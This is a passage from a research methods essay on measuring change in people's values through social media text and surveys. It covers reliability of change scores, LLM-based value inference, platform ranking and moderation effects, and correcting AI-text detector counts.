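reliability of change = (reliability at wave 1 + reliability at wave 2 − 2 × correlation between waves) ÷ (2 − 2 × correlation between waves)

With a respectable reliability of 0.8 at each wave and a correlation of 0.7 between them, this gives

(0.8 + 0.8 − 1.4) ÷ (2 − 1.4) = 0.2 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.33

Only a third of the variation in people's apparent changes is real. The share may be even lower in the Dutch panel. Ranks there correlated at 0.53 after one year, and if few people changed in that year, 0.53 is a rough estimate of the questionnaire's reliability. Measured changes over the full twelve years would then have a reliability of (1.06 − 0.88) ÷ (2 − 0.88), or about 0.16.

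This limits the correlation any validation study can find. Suppose a questionnaire and a trace measure both have a change reliability of 0.33 and reflect exactly the same real changes. Their change scores would correlate at only 0.33. If the real changes they reflect correlated at 0.3, the expected correlation between change scores would be 0.1, and a researcher would need almost 800 people for an 80% chance of detecting it.

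Change scores can be reliable if each measurement is precise and people really do change by different amounts. In one sample in *Ecological Momentary Assessment as a Measure of Intervention Change*, a rumination questionnaire had reliabilities of 0.94 and 0.95 and a correlation of only 0.55 between waves. Its change score, adjusted for people's starting level, had a reliability of 0.90. A values study could ask its questions twice at each wave and average the answers. In the example above, that would halve the noise and raise the reliability of change from 0.33 to 0.5. Waiting instead until the correlation between waves had fallen to 0.5 would raise the reliability to 0.6.

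Low reliability doesn't rule out a real trend in the population. As *Beyond classical metrics* points out, if everyone changes by the same amount, even a perfect instrument gives change scores with almost no reliability, because there are no differences between people to detect. The average can still show a clear change, since random errors mostly cancel out over thousands of people. Errors that affect everyone the same way, such as those caused by a word acquiring a new meaning, do not cancel out.

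### Values in people's own words

A trace measure can be valid even when it disagrees with a questionnaire. In *Values in Words* (2015), Boyd, Wilson and colleagues argue that the two measure different things. In 2014 they recruited 767 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks. Participants wrote for at least six minutes about the values that guide their lives, and for another six about everything they had done in the past week. They also completed Schwartz's 57-item survey.

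The researchers used software to find words that tended to occur together. This gave them 16 value themes, such as faith, honesty and work, and 27 behaviour themes, such as chores, gaming and seeing friends. Each person's score for a theme was the percentage of their words that belonged to it.

The value themes overlapped only weakly with the questionnaire. People who wrote more about religion scored higher on tradition and lower on self-direction, but writing about work had no notable link with any of Schwartz's ten values, including achievement. One participant wrote about working hard and making money honestly, and work words made up 4.76% of that essay, compared with an average of 1.10%. On the questionnaire, that person's rating for achievement was almost exactly their own average across all items.

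The value themes were linked to 14 of the 27 behaviour themes, while the questionnaire was linked to only six. Boyd and colleagues conclude that a fixed list of values misses much of what people consider important, and that simply asking them is more informative.

The evidence that the two methods differ is stronger than the evidence that people's own words are better. The study counted a link wherever one score explained at least 1% of the variation in another, which requires a correlation of only 0.1, and sixteen themes have more chances to reach that level than ten values. Each person also wrote both essays, so a new father might mention his baby in both because the baby is on his mind, whether or not family now ranks above his other values.

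Boyd and colleagues then applied their value themes to the status updates of 130,828 Facebook users, 1,260 of whom had completed the questionnaire. The themes overlapped with the questionnaire even less than in the essays, perhaps because people rarely describe their values in status updates. The themes again had far more links with behaviour than the questionnaire did, but this time the value words and behaviour words came from the same posts, which could inflate the number of links. The researchers reduced this problem by removing words that appeared in both lists, but someone who posts about church will probably still use related words of both kinds. They also pooled each user's posts, so the study cannot show whether anyone's values changed.

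### A month of chats with a bot

Yun and colleagues tested whether a language model could work out people's values from casual conversation. Twenty people in their twenties chatted with "Day", a bot built on Claude Sonnet 4. Its instructions were to act as a curious friend, and they did not mention values. On average, participants sent 159 messages over 24 days. They also answered Schwartz's 57-item portrait questionnaire. A language model then answered the same items on their behalf, using only their chats.

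On a scale from 1 to 6, the model's answers exactly matched the participants' answers 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. For the nineteen values, the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of about 0.58.

These figures are hard to judge without a simple baseline. A model that guessed 4 for every question would be within one point whenever the person answered 3, 4 or 5. Most people also rate caring for those close to them above having power over others, so a model could get part of a person's ranking of values right without reading any chats. A stricter test would check whether a person's own chats predict their answers better than a stranger's chats do.

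Some of the errors arose because the model treated values that participants hadn't discussed as unimportant to them. One man rated the security of his country 5, but the model gave it 2 because the subject had never come up. Another participant rated caring for nature 6, and the model gave it 2, although he had talked about meditation and thought the connection was obvious. Overall, the model overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition. A study of change could similarly record a false decline in a value that someone still held but had stopped discussing.

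Participants compared charts of their questionnaire scores and the model's scores without knowing which was which, and 15 of the 20 chose the questionnaire chart as the better description of them. Even so, 13 left the study convinced that AI can understand human values. Their approval is weak evidence that the model was accurate, because a fluent explanation can persuade people. One man had rated national security 5, while the model had given it a 2. After reading the model's explanation, he said that the model was right and he just didn't think about it. He may have learned something about himself, or the explanation may have persuaded him to give up a correct answer.

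### Why a model's knowledge cannot replace survey trends

Researchers might use a language model's knowledge of a country where no survey exists. Daryani and colleagues tested how well this works by comparing World Values Survey results from 40 countries with the answers of four models (Gemini 3.6 Flash, GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6-Plus and Claude Opus 4.8). They asked each model what share of a country's population would choose each answer, repeated every question ten times, and placed the average answers on the same map as the survey data.

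The models estimated countries' most recent surveyed positions well, with an average error of 0.15 to 0.24 units. By comparison, the average country lies 0.40 units from the centre of the map, and the models were off by 0.49 to 0.62 units when the prompt named no country.

The models did much worse on change. As described earlier, they lagged by several years, understated movement and missed most reversals. They also showed more change in the four most stable countries than the surveys did. Claude's estimates for Zimbabwe reversed direction at the right time but moved only 19% of the actual distance. Adding the year of the latest survey to the prompt barely improved the models' accuracy.

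For most countries, the models got the general direction right. But nearly all the countries had moved towards secular and self-expression values, so a model could do this by moving every country the same way. The researchers therefore compared each step in a model's path with the country's actual change in the same years, then shuffled the steps between periods and compared them again. If a model's path reflects when a country changed, shuffling should make the match worse. The match got clearly worse for Gemini and only just worse for Claude, with no significant difference for GPT-5.5 or Qwen. When the researchers left out nine countries with incomplete data, shuffling made the match significantly worse only for Gemini.

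A researcher with survey data for 2001 and 2012 should not fill the gap with a model's estimate for 2006. The estimate would tend to show slow, steady modernisation even if the trend had reversed in between. Averaging several models may not help much, since three of the four placed countries too high on self-expression. Checking a trace measure against such estimates would be even worse, because a measure that drifted in the same direction for unrelated reasons would appear valid.

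The results don't show that models are bad at labelling values in old texts, because labelling depends on the text a model is given rather than on what it has learned about a country. Daryani and colleagues also note that a model may contain historical knowledge that naming a year doesn't bring out.

Researchers can also train a model on dated texts. *Extracting Affect Aggregates from Longitudinal Social Media Data with Temporal Adapters* (2024) adapts language models to British tweets from successive periods around the start of the pandemic, then asks them questions from surveys by the polling company YouGov. The paper compares the models' answers with YouGov's weekly or monthly results on fear, sadness, approval of the government and attitudes to the health service. This method ties each estimate to what people wrote at the time, but moods and approval ratings change much faster than values.

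### Tests of change in emotions and mental health

The best tests of change validity concern emotions, because some surveys measure these every week. *Social media emotion macroscopes reflect emotional experiences in society at large* (Garcia, Pellert and colleagues, 2021) compares 1.5 billion British tweets with a weekly YouGov survey of about 2,000 people. The researchers measured emotions in the tweets with word lists and a trained classifier, and gave men and women equal weight because men wrote more than 60% of the tweets. They registered their hypotheses in advance and tested them on data up to October 2020, then again on data from the following months, which had not yet happened when they made their predictions.

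| Survey answer | Method | Correlation up to October 2020 | Correlation in the later period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sad | Word list | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Sad | Classifier | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Scared | Word list | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Scared | Classifier | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Happy | Word list | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Happy | Classifier | 0.58 | 0.55 |

Agreement with the surveys remained good for sadness in the later period but weakened for fear, probably because much of the earlier correlation for fear came from the huge spike at the start of the pandemic. The word list for positive emotions failed almost completely, so a method that works for one emotion can't be assumed to work for others.

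Mangalik and colleagues made a similar comparison in the United States, using about a billion tweets from two million people. From week to week in 2020, their national depression score correlated at 0.34 with sadness reported to the polling company Gallup, and their anxiety score correlated at 0.67 with reported worry. They also found that the tweet scores and survey answers agreed over time within counties, which is more relevant to measuring change than a comparison between counties.

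Counting emotion words has worked badly as a measure of individuals' feelings. Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019), in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window*, used four studies in which young adults reported their feelings throughout the day. The emotion words in their Facebook posts neither predicted nor followed from those feelings. Human judges could tell from the same posts how the writers felt, so the posts contained information that the word counts did not capture. *The Language of Well-Being* reports a similar failure for speech. In that study, 185 students wore audio recorders for a week and rated their emotions four times a day, but their use of emotion words did not significantly track their ratings.

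These failures are compatible with the British results. Averaging over millions of tweets removes much of the noise that obscures the signal in one person's posts. People also write about others' feelings. Garcia and colleagues found that tweets with sadness words were 75% more likely than other tweets to refer to a third person. A national series may therefore reflect the mood of people around the writers, even if it is a poor measure of the writers' own mood. This would both help and complicate the measurement of values, since people often write about other people's values to criticise them.

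The World Happiness Report (2022) describes the British study alongside a similar one in Austria, and treats these short-lived emotions separately from longer-term well-being. Values change even more slowly, so the same test is much harder to run on them. The British study had dozens of weekly surveys in each period, while the European Social Survey provides about ten rounds in two decades. With ten points, even a correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.89. Two series that both drift upwards will correlate even if they are unrelated, so researchers should compare the changes between rounds rather than the levels.

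None of these studies validated a change in values. The Facebook study by Mukta, Ali and Mahmud described earlier came closest, but it may not have surveyed the same people twice.

### Errors in the surveys

A trace measure can't agree perfectly with a survey that has its own errors. Garcia and colleagues report that parallel weekly polls during the 2020 US election campaign correlated at only 0.66 on support for Joe Biden and 0.53 on support for Donald Trump. By that standard, the correlations of 0.6 to 0.7 for sadness are good.

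Small samples are one reason that surveys disagree. Mangalik and colleagues found that Gallup's yearly sadness scores had a reliability of 0.33 with a minimum of 50 respondents per county, while the Twitter scores reached 0.97 with a minimum of 50 users. The higher figure means only that different groups of Twitter users from the same county gave similar results. If Twitter users were all more anxious than their neighbours, the scores could be just as reliable and still overstate the county's anxiety.

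Respondents also misunderstand questions or present themselves favourably. When one of Yun's participants saw the model's answers, she realised that she had misread items about leadership. Another, who is Korean, said that Koreans tend to choose the middle of the scale. A third thought people adjust their answers to feel better about themselves. If such habits stay constant, they may cancel out when a researcher compares two survey waves. If they change, for example because admitting to an interest in wealth becomes more acceptable, they will create a false trend.

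Survey data are incomplete because some people never answer and some questions are not asked. In the World Values Survey data, Daryani and colleagues found that missing items were concentrated among politically and morally sensitive questions in authoritarian, religious and post-conflict societies. Iraq's position on their map is based on eight of the usual 13 components. Survey waves can also be many years apart. India's last two took place in 2012 and 2023, so if a trace measure showed its values shifting in 2016 and shifting back by 2020, the survey could not confirm or refute this.

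Online surveys now also receive answers written by AI. In 2014, Boyd and colleagues screened out careless participants with items that told them to pick a particular answer, and checked the essays by hand for coherence and plagiarism. Current language models can follow such instructions and write coherent, original essays, so passing these checks is no longer good evidence that a person wrote the response.

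The errors that Daryani and colleagues measured give a rough idea of how much AI-generated answers could distort a survey. Suppose one in ten respondents in a new online wave submitted the answers that a model gives when no country is named. These answers lay about half a unit or more from the typical country's real position, so the country would appear to move by 0.05 to 0.06 units. That is more than half the median distance the four stable countries moved over the whole period. A model given the respondent's country and age would probably distort the average less, but its answers would be harder to detect. In-person interviews largely avoid the problem, although some people are less frank with an interviewer.

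### Designing a test for values

A convincing test could build on the donation study suggested earlier, with the questionnaires a few years apart. It should include many people who are likely to change, such as adults under 40, because a sample in which nobody changes can't show whether a measure detects change. It should also include people who change jobs or start discussing new subjects while their questionnaire answers stay the same, to see whether the trace measure wrongly shows a change. The trace measure should predict the later answers better than a forecast that repeats the earlier ones.

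If people answer the questionnaires close together in time, they may remember their previous answers. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) avoids this by dividing Schwartz's 57 portraits into three parallel forms, each with one portrait for each of the nineteen refined values, so nobody rates the same portrait twice. One portrait is too little to measure a single value well, so the researchers compare only the four higher-order groups of values.

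In one experiment, talking with a language model temporarily shifted people's priorities towards openness to change and self-enhancement, and away from conservation and self-transcendence. A validation study therefore needs a later follow-up to separate a passing shift from a lasting one. Similar experiments could also provide a first test of trace measures. Researchers could collect participants' writing before and after the conversation, then check whether a value classifier detects a shift already found with the questionnaire.

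## Telling platform changes from value change

Researchers can ask the same survey questions in every wave, but social media companies often change how they rank posts, which posts they remove and how long a post can be. Any of these changes can alter the values people express, or see others express, even if the values they hold stay the same. Google's changes to its search engine similarly distorted Flu Trends' flu estimates.

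### The mix of values in a feed

Ranking matters most when a researcher samples popular posts or the posts that people see. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, whose software reorders feeds on X, show how much it can change such a sample. GPT-4o scores each post from 0 to 6 on each of Schwartz's nineteen refined values, where 0 means that the post doesn't express the value or contradicts it. Each value also has a weight from −1 to 1, depending on how much of it the user wants to see:

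post's score = sum over all values of (weight × value score)

Suppose a post about nursing a sick parent scores 6 for caring and 1 for achievement. For a user who gives caring a weight of 1 and achievement a weight of −0.5, the post scores 5.5 and appears near the top. For a user with those two weights swapped, it scores −2 and appears much lower.

In the first experiment, 141 people saw two versions of their own feed side by side, one in X's usual order and one ranked by a value they considered important. They picked out the value-ranked feed in 76.1% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised feeds ranked by caring 89.7% of the time but did no better than chance with interpersonal conformity. In the second experiment, 250 people chose how much weight the ranking gave each value. Those who changed one weight recognised the resulting feed 72.6% of the time, and those who changed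 several recognised it 61.5% of the time. A platform could therefore adjust several values at once, and many users might not notice.

The researchers also examined the feeds of 47 people who could adjust all nineteen weights. The users' changes produced an order that barely correlated with X's (rank correlation 0.06). To measure how strongly a feed expressed each value, the researchers added up its posts' scores, counting posts near the top more heavily. In X's usual order, values focused on oneself averaged 4.14 and values focused on others 1.55. After the users' changes, self-transcendence rose by 4.47 and openness to change by 3.83, while conservation and self-enhancement each rose by about 1.3.

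All four groups rose because the software ranked posts that express values above posts that express none. The mix of values in the feeds changed although nobody had written a new post, and anyone who sampled the feeds before and after could have mistaken this design choice for a change in the users' values. GPT-4o supplied the scores for both the ranking and the measurement, so the exact sizes of the increases depend on how it scored the posts.

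### Hiding posts and removing them

*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two trials, each with 100,000 users, that separate what people see from what they write on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. In the second trial, Nextdoor hid offensive posts from the newsfeeds of a random half of the users, who then saw 95% fewer of them than the other half did. The two groups' own writing did not detectably differ over the next 60 days. But a moderate change in offensive writing could have gone undetected because such writing is rare. Users in the first trial averaged about 0.002 offensive posts in a month, and a change of half that size might have gone unnoticed.

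Removing posts can affect what users post later more than hiding them does. Grüning and Katsaros cite a Facebook study in which users became less likely to post similar comments after Facebook removed theirs and notified them, while hiding comments had no significant effect. They also cite research on Reddit's 2015 ban of several prominent communities, after which the users who stayed on Reddit posted less hate speech. Those users may have become more tolerant, or they may have learned what Reddit would no longer allow.

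People's writing can also change after they start using a feed. In *Algorithmic Cultivation*, Pal, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied Bluesky, a social network where users choose among many feeds. They compared 66,113 people who began to engage with a news feed with 74,850 who never did, matching the groups on their earlier language and activity. Afterwards, the first group used about 36% more anger words, a small difference relative to the variation between users. But people chose when to engage, so someone angered by a new war might start liking news posts and writing angry ones in the same week, even if the feed had no influence on them.

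### How likes and shares reward outrage

Platforms also affect what people write through the reactions their posts receive. For *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues collected 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 users. Half the users had tweeted about the confirmation hearings of the US judge Brett Kavanaugh, and half about an airline that dragged a passenger off a plane. The researchers used a classifier to identify tweets that expressed moral outrage, then tested whether likes and shares for outrage on one day predicted more outrage the next. They adjusted for each user's number of tweets, number of followers, outrage in the previous week and reactions to other tweets.

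When reactions to someone's outrage doubled, that person expressed 2% to 3% more outrage the next day. For someone who expresses outrage in 10% of tweets, that is a rise to 10.2% or 10.3%. The effect is tiny for one person, but it is about as much as Australian views on obedience change in half a year. A ranking change that brought more likes to outraged posts could therefore produce a trend as large as many real changes in values.

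The tweets alone can't establish that likes caused the increase, so the researchers ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants scrolled through either an outraged or a calm feed, then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, with an incentive to collect likes. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes, and participants chose them more often as they went on. The odds of choosing one rose by about 10% per choice among those who had seen the calm feed and 4% among those who had seen the outraged feed, most of whom chose outrage from the start. In the second experiment, neutral tweets earned more likes for the group with the calm feed, and those participants learned to choose them.

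Anyone's moral convictions are unlikely to have changed during 30 choices. Brady and colleagues stress that they measured expressed outrage, not the emotion itself. Readers can easily confuse the two. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they had been when they wrote a tweet, and found that other people judged them to be more outraged than they reported. A classifier trained on readers' judgements may also overestimate how outraged people were.

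### Length limits and new features

Twitter doubled its limit from 140 to 280 characters on 7 November 2017. Before then, 9% of English tweets were exactly 140 characters long, according to *Adoption of Twitter's New Length Limit* (2020). With more room, someone who had written only "Close the border" could add a reason, and a value classifier might now find security or tradition in the tweet. *Brevity is the Soul of Twitter* (Jaidka, Zhou and Lelkes, 2019) found that political discussion became more civil after the change, more plausibly because people had room to be polite than because they suddenly became more considerate.

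Smaller platform changes can also affect the data. Malik and Pfeffer, in *Identifying Platform Effects in Social Media Data*, estimate that average film ratings on Netflix jumped by about 3% around 12 March 2004. They found no public record of a change to the site, and Netflix did not answer their question about it. An earlier analysis had found the same jump among people who rated films both before and after that date, so new users can't explain it. The jump may have happened because Netflix reworded the labels on its rating scale. The effect of Facebook's "People You May Know" feature is clearer. When Facebook introduced it in March 2008, the number of friendships that users in its New Orleans network formed each day nearly doubled, probably because of the feature rather than because users had become twice as sociable.

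### Migration and coordinated accounts

A change on one platform can also send people to another. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes an experiment in India in which some users received random posts instead of personalised ones. They spent 35% less time on the platform over a month and reported spending more time on others. If the angriest users leave one site for another, the composition effect will make the first look calmer and the second angrier.

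Bans also give people something new to discuss. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (Ahmed, 2026) examines posts on Voat, a site similar to Reddit, from around the time Reddit restricted some of its communities. It counts posts that describe a move from Reddit separately from posts that only discuss bans or censorship, since complaining about a ban doesn't show that someone moved. A value classifier might mark many of these complaints as support for freedom, although the people who wrote them may have valued freedom just as much before the ban.

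Coordinated accounts, which one group runs to promote a message, can make values appear to change when real users' values haven't. Suppose 50,000 people write 200,000 posts a month, and 10% of each person's posts express tradition. An organisation then sets up 200 accounts that each publish 50 posts a month praising tradition. The share of all posts expressing tradition rises to 14.3%. If the researcher instead calculates the share for each account and averages those shares, the result rises only to about 10.4%. Removing known fake accounts is only a partial fix. *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), an article from the University of Technology Sydney, notes that state-backed campaigns rotate accounts and keep them below detection thresholds.

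### Checks for a platform effect

The researcher should start with a dated log of changes to ranking, moderation, post length and features, including who received each change and when it ended. Companies often don't disclose the most important changes. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) reports that Facebook made 63 emergency changes to its feed around the 2020 US election, during a published experiment that compared this feed with a chronological one. The share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24%, so the experiment was not comparing the chronological feed with Facebook's normal one. The public still doesn't know when most of the changes began.

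The next step is to compare the trend with trends on other platforms and among users the change didn't affect. Comparing changes is better than comparing levels, because platforms differ even when people discuss the same event. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) found average toxicity scores of about 0.33 on Reddit and 0.17 on Twitter after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Unaffected users of the same platform are often a closer comparison. Twitter kept the old 140-character limit for Japanese, Korean and Chinese, in which that many characters can convey more (Gligorić, Częstochowska and colleagues, 2022, *Anticipated versus Actual Effects of Platform Design Change*). If tweets in both English and Japanese began to express more benevolence that November, the new limit would be an unlikely cause.

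The researcher should also choose outcomes that a change in values should not affect, such as the average length of posts or the share that mention the weather. If these jump at the same time as a value does, the platform or the data collection has probably changed. It also suggests this when opposing values rise together, as in the re-ranked feeds on X.

Finally, a statistical model can allow for a jump at a date in the log. Malik and Pfeffer use a version of this one:

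prevalence = starting level + slope × time + jump × after + change in slope × time × after

In the model, time is zero on the date of the change, and "after" is 0 before that date and 1 from then on. If a value rises by 0.1 points a month both before and after a ranking change but jumps by 2 points on the day of the change, the model separates the jump from the steady rise. It can't show what caused the jump, because an election or a disaster on the same day would also produce one. Measurements from neighbouring days also tend to be similar, which makes ordinary margins of error too narrow. Researchers can check the result by running the model on dates with no platform change and counting how often it finds a jump of similar size.

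Some effects also build up slowly. Few people wrote long tweets immediately after Twitter raised its character limit, so part of the effect would appear in this model as a change in slope and could be mistaken for a gradual change in values.

### A rise on one platform

Suppose a researcher tracks moral language on platform A, which changes its ranking on 1 June, and on platforms B and C, which do not.

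| Share of posts with moral language | May | June |
|---|---|---|
| Most-viewed posts on A | 10% | 14% |
| Random sample of all posts on A | 10% | 11% |
| Posts by users of A who keep a chronological feed | 10% | 10% |
| Random samples of posts on B and C | 10% | 10% |

If the country had become more concerned with morality, B and C should show some of the rise, particularly among people who also use A. About three points of the four-point rise on A come from changes in which posts people were shown, since the most-viewed posts changed much more than the posts people wrote. A new length limit is an unlikely explanation, because the average length of posts on A is the same in both months.

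The remaining point could come from new users, so the researcher should check whether people who posted in both months changed. If they did, they may be copying what they now see or responding to likes. The users with a chronological feed help rule out a news event that mattered only on A. They are an imperfect comparison because they chose that feed, and because the likes they receive still depend partly on how A ranks their posts for others.

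### When platforms do change people

These checks could also remove real changes in values. A platform that rewards outrage for years might eventually make people care more about punishing wrongdoers, and a researcher who treated every jump in the data as an artifact of the platform would miss that change.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this reply in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm gave Republican priorities, such as immigration and crime, 4.7 percentage points more support than those who stayed. Those who switched were also more likely to follow conservative accounts (11.7% compared with 8.0%). People who switched from the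 algorithm to the chronological feed showed no comparable change in either direction.

Gauthier and colleagues conclude that the algorithm has lasting effects, partly because people keep following the accounts it led them to. This is plausible, but the evidence that the effect lasts is indirect because nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. The experiment also measured political opinions rather than broad values, and party loyalty did not change. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) describes another experiment, which cut people's exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% and found no measurable effect on their attitudes. However, Facebook's emergency changes were already reducing such content for everyone.

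To separate a lasting effect from a change in display or rewards, researchers need to measure people's values outside the platform and continue after the feature is gone:

| | Posts people see | Posts people write | Values questionnaire a year after the feature ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in display | Change | Stay the same | Same as before |
| Change in rewards | May change | Change while the rewards last | Same as before |
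| Value change | May change | Probably change on other platforms too | Different |

An experiment like the one on X could provide this evidence if it returned everyone to the same type of feed after several months and repeated a values questionnaire a year later, as in the trial of AI assistants suggested earlier. If participants kept following accounts they had found through the algorithm, though, their feeds would still differ, and the researchers could not tell whether a difference in values would last without that influence. They could test this by restoring the original list of followed accounts for a random half of the participants who agreed to it.

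## Estimating how much of the text was written with AI

Since late 2022, people have used AI to write or edit a growing share of what they post online. If AI-generated text expresses some values more often than people's own writing does, the values expressed in a set of texts can change even when the writers' priorities have not changed. To judge how large this effect could be, a researcher needs to know how much of the text came from AI and how the values in it differ from those people would have expressed unaided.

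### Generated, edited, suggested and imitated text

Suppose Helen opposes a plan to move her village's war memorial. Writing alone, she would post, "Leave it where it is. My grandfather's name is on it." AI could affect what she posts in several ways:

| Kind of text | Example | Effect on a record of human values |
|---|---|---|
| Fully generated | Helen asks an assistant for "a post against moving the memorial" and publishes the result | Contaminates it, because the assistant chose which values to appeal to |
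| AI-edited | An assistant turns her draft into "Let's honour our history and keep the square welcoming to all" | Partly contaminates it, by mixing her values with the assistant's |
| Accepted suggestions | She types "We should respect" and accepts the suggested ending "everyone's views" | May contaminate it slightly, because she approved words she might not have thought of |
| Adopted phrasing | After months of reading AI text, she writes "our shared heritage" by herself | Does not contaminate it, because her language has really changed |

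Fully generated text still contains some information about Helen, since she chose the subject and which side to argue. Text from an automated account has no such person behind it, so researchers should exclude it where possible. AI suggestions that Helen accepts are harder to classify, partly because experiments suggest that writing assistants can change people's opinions as well as their words.

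Many people may already have adopted phrasing from AI. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that people have begun to use AI-like patterns even in speech. *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) describes a loop in which people absorb the models' style and then produce text that trains later models. A study of language should count this as real change, but it isn't evidence that values have changed, because Helen may be using a new phrase for a priority she already had.

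### Correcting a detector's count

An AI detector is a program that estimates whether AI wrote or edited a text. Some detectors learn from labelled examples of human and AI writing. Others measure how predictable the words are to a language model, since AI text tends to be more predictable than human text. Both kinds make mistakes, so a researcher can correct their counts with the same formula used to correct a value classifier's counts.

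Suppose a detector flags 12% of texts, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97. The false positive rate is 1 − 0.97, or 0.03, so the estimate is

(0.12 − 0.03) ÷ (0.80 − 0.03) = 11.7%

The corrected estimate of 11.7% is close to the raw 12% only because the detector's errors nearly cancel. Out of 1,000 texts, it misses about 23 of the 117 that AI wrote and wrongly flags about 26 that people wrote.

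The estimate depends heavily on the error rates. If the specificity were 0.90, the same 12% would imply an AI share of only 2.9%. If the specificity were 0.97 but the sensitivity only 0.36, the AI share would be 27%.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, measured false positives using snapshots of the web that the non-profit Common Crawl had saved since 2019. Hardly any web text came from AI before 2022, so they treated every flag on a page from those years as an error. They had set their main detector, an open version of Pangram, to flag 1% of human texts in a standard test. Among web pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of those in English and 28.5% of those that combined English with another language.

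These flags were almost certainly mistakes. A newer commercial version, Pangram 4, flagged only two of 20,100 old pages, and neither was among the 1,593 the open version flagged. False positives clustered on the same websites, perhaps because the detector reacted to page templates. Researchers studying a forum could run the same check on its old posts instead of trusting a detector's advertised accuracy.

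Sensitivity is harder to measure because nobody knows which recent pages AI wrote. Visokay and colleagues relied on collections of known AI text, some of it from models released in 2023. Their main detector's sensitivity ranged from 0.66 to 1.00 across the English collections it had not been trained on. If newer models are harder to detect, assuming a fixed sensitivity will make the growth of AI text look slower than it is.

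### Short texts, other languages and unusual writers

Short texts give detectors little evidence. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, therefore left out LinkedIn posts of fewer than 50 words. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, analysed only Reddit texts of at least 250 tokens, or roughly 190 words, which excluded about three-quarters of the comments they collected. Almost all search queries and many chat messages are shorter than both minimums, so the share written with AI is largely unknown.

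A change in text length can also create a false trend. Between 2019 and 2026, the share of web pages with 300 words or more rose from 49.1% to 54.3%. Detectors identify a larger share of the AI text on long pages, so the flagged share would have risen slightly even if AI's true share had stayed the same. Visokay and colleagues therefore adjusted for length.

Languages other than English are a larger problem. In a collection of non-English AI texts, the open version of Pangram detected only 36% and Pangram 4 detected 71%. More than half of the non-English pages in the web study were in languages the researchers hadn't tested. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) reports that, according to Pangram 4.1's documentation, the detector is not meant for AI translations. If someone writes a post in Tamil and publishes an AI translation into English, the post may still express only the author's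 values even though AI produced the English wording.

Detectors may also be less accurate for some groups of writers than for others. Liang (2026), in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact*, tested seven widely used detectors on essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam. The detectors wrongly classified more than half of these essays as AI text, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. Non-native writers often used more predictable wording. When ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary in their essays, the detectors flagged fewer of them.

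Those were early detectors, and the best current ones make far fewer mistakes on ordinary text. But researchers still need to check how often a detector makes mistakes on each group they study. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) found that an old detector flagged 1.9% of posts by Reddit users who were probably autistic and 1.5% of posts by other users. The difference is small, and some of the flagged posts may have come from AI. If a detector does wrongly flag one group more often, the flagged share of all posts will rise as that group writes a larger share of them, even if AI use stays the same.

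Detectors disagree with one another too. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran a second detector, GPTZero, on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI text and 500 it had labelled as human. GPTZero agreed with 490 of the human labels but only 392 of the AI labels. It isn't clear which detector was right about the other 108 articles.

### Estimating the share from word frequencies

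A researcher can also estimate AI's share of a whole collection without classifying any single text. Liang's method treats the collection as a mixture of human and AI writing and works in three steps:

1. Collect texts that people wrote before ChatGPT's release, and have a language model write similar ones.
2. Measure how often each word appears in the human texts and in the AI texts.
3. Find the AI share that makes the words in the new collection most likely.

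For each sentence, the model assumes

probability = (1 − AI share) × probability in human text + AI share × probability in AI text

For example, suppose "meticulous" appears in one of every 1,000 human sentences and 21 of every 1,000 AI sentences. If it appears in five of every 1,000 sentences in a new collection, the AI share is (5 − 1) ÷ (21 − 1), or 20%. This is the same correction as before, treating the word as a detector that misses nearly all AI sentences but rarely flags human ones. One word is unreliable because people's word choices change over time, so Liang combines many words, mainly adjectives.

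In reviews of papers submitted to the AI conference ICLR in 2024, "meticulous" was about 35 times as likely to appear in a sentence as before, and "commendable" about ten times. When Liang mixed human and AI reviews in known proportions, the estimated AI share was within 2.4 percentage points of the truth. Several detectors that classified sentences one at a time gave almost the same estimate regardless of the true share.

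The method can't identify which texts came from AI, so researchers can't use it to remove AI text from a collection or to follow one person over time. It may also miss light editing. Liang found that ChatGPT proofreading alone could not explain the rise in the estimate for conference reviews, which suggests that the estimate mostly reflects heavier use.

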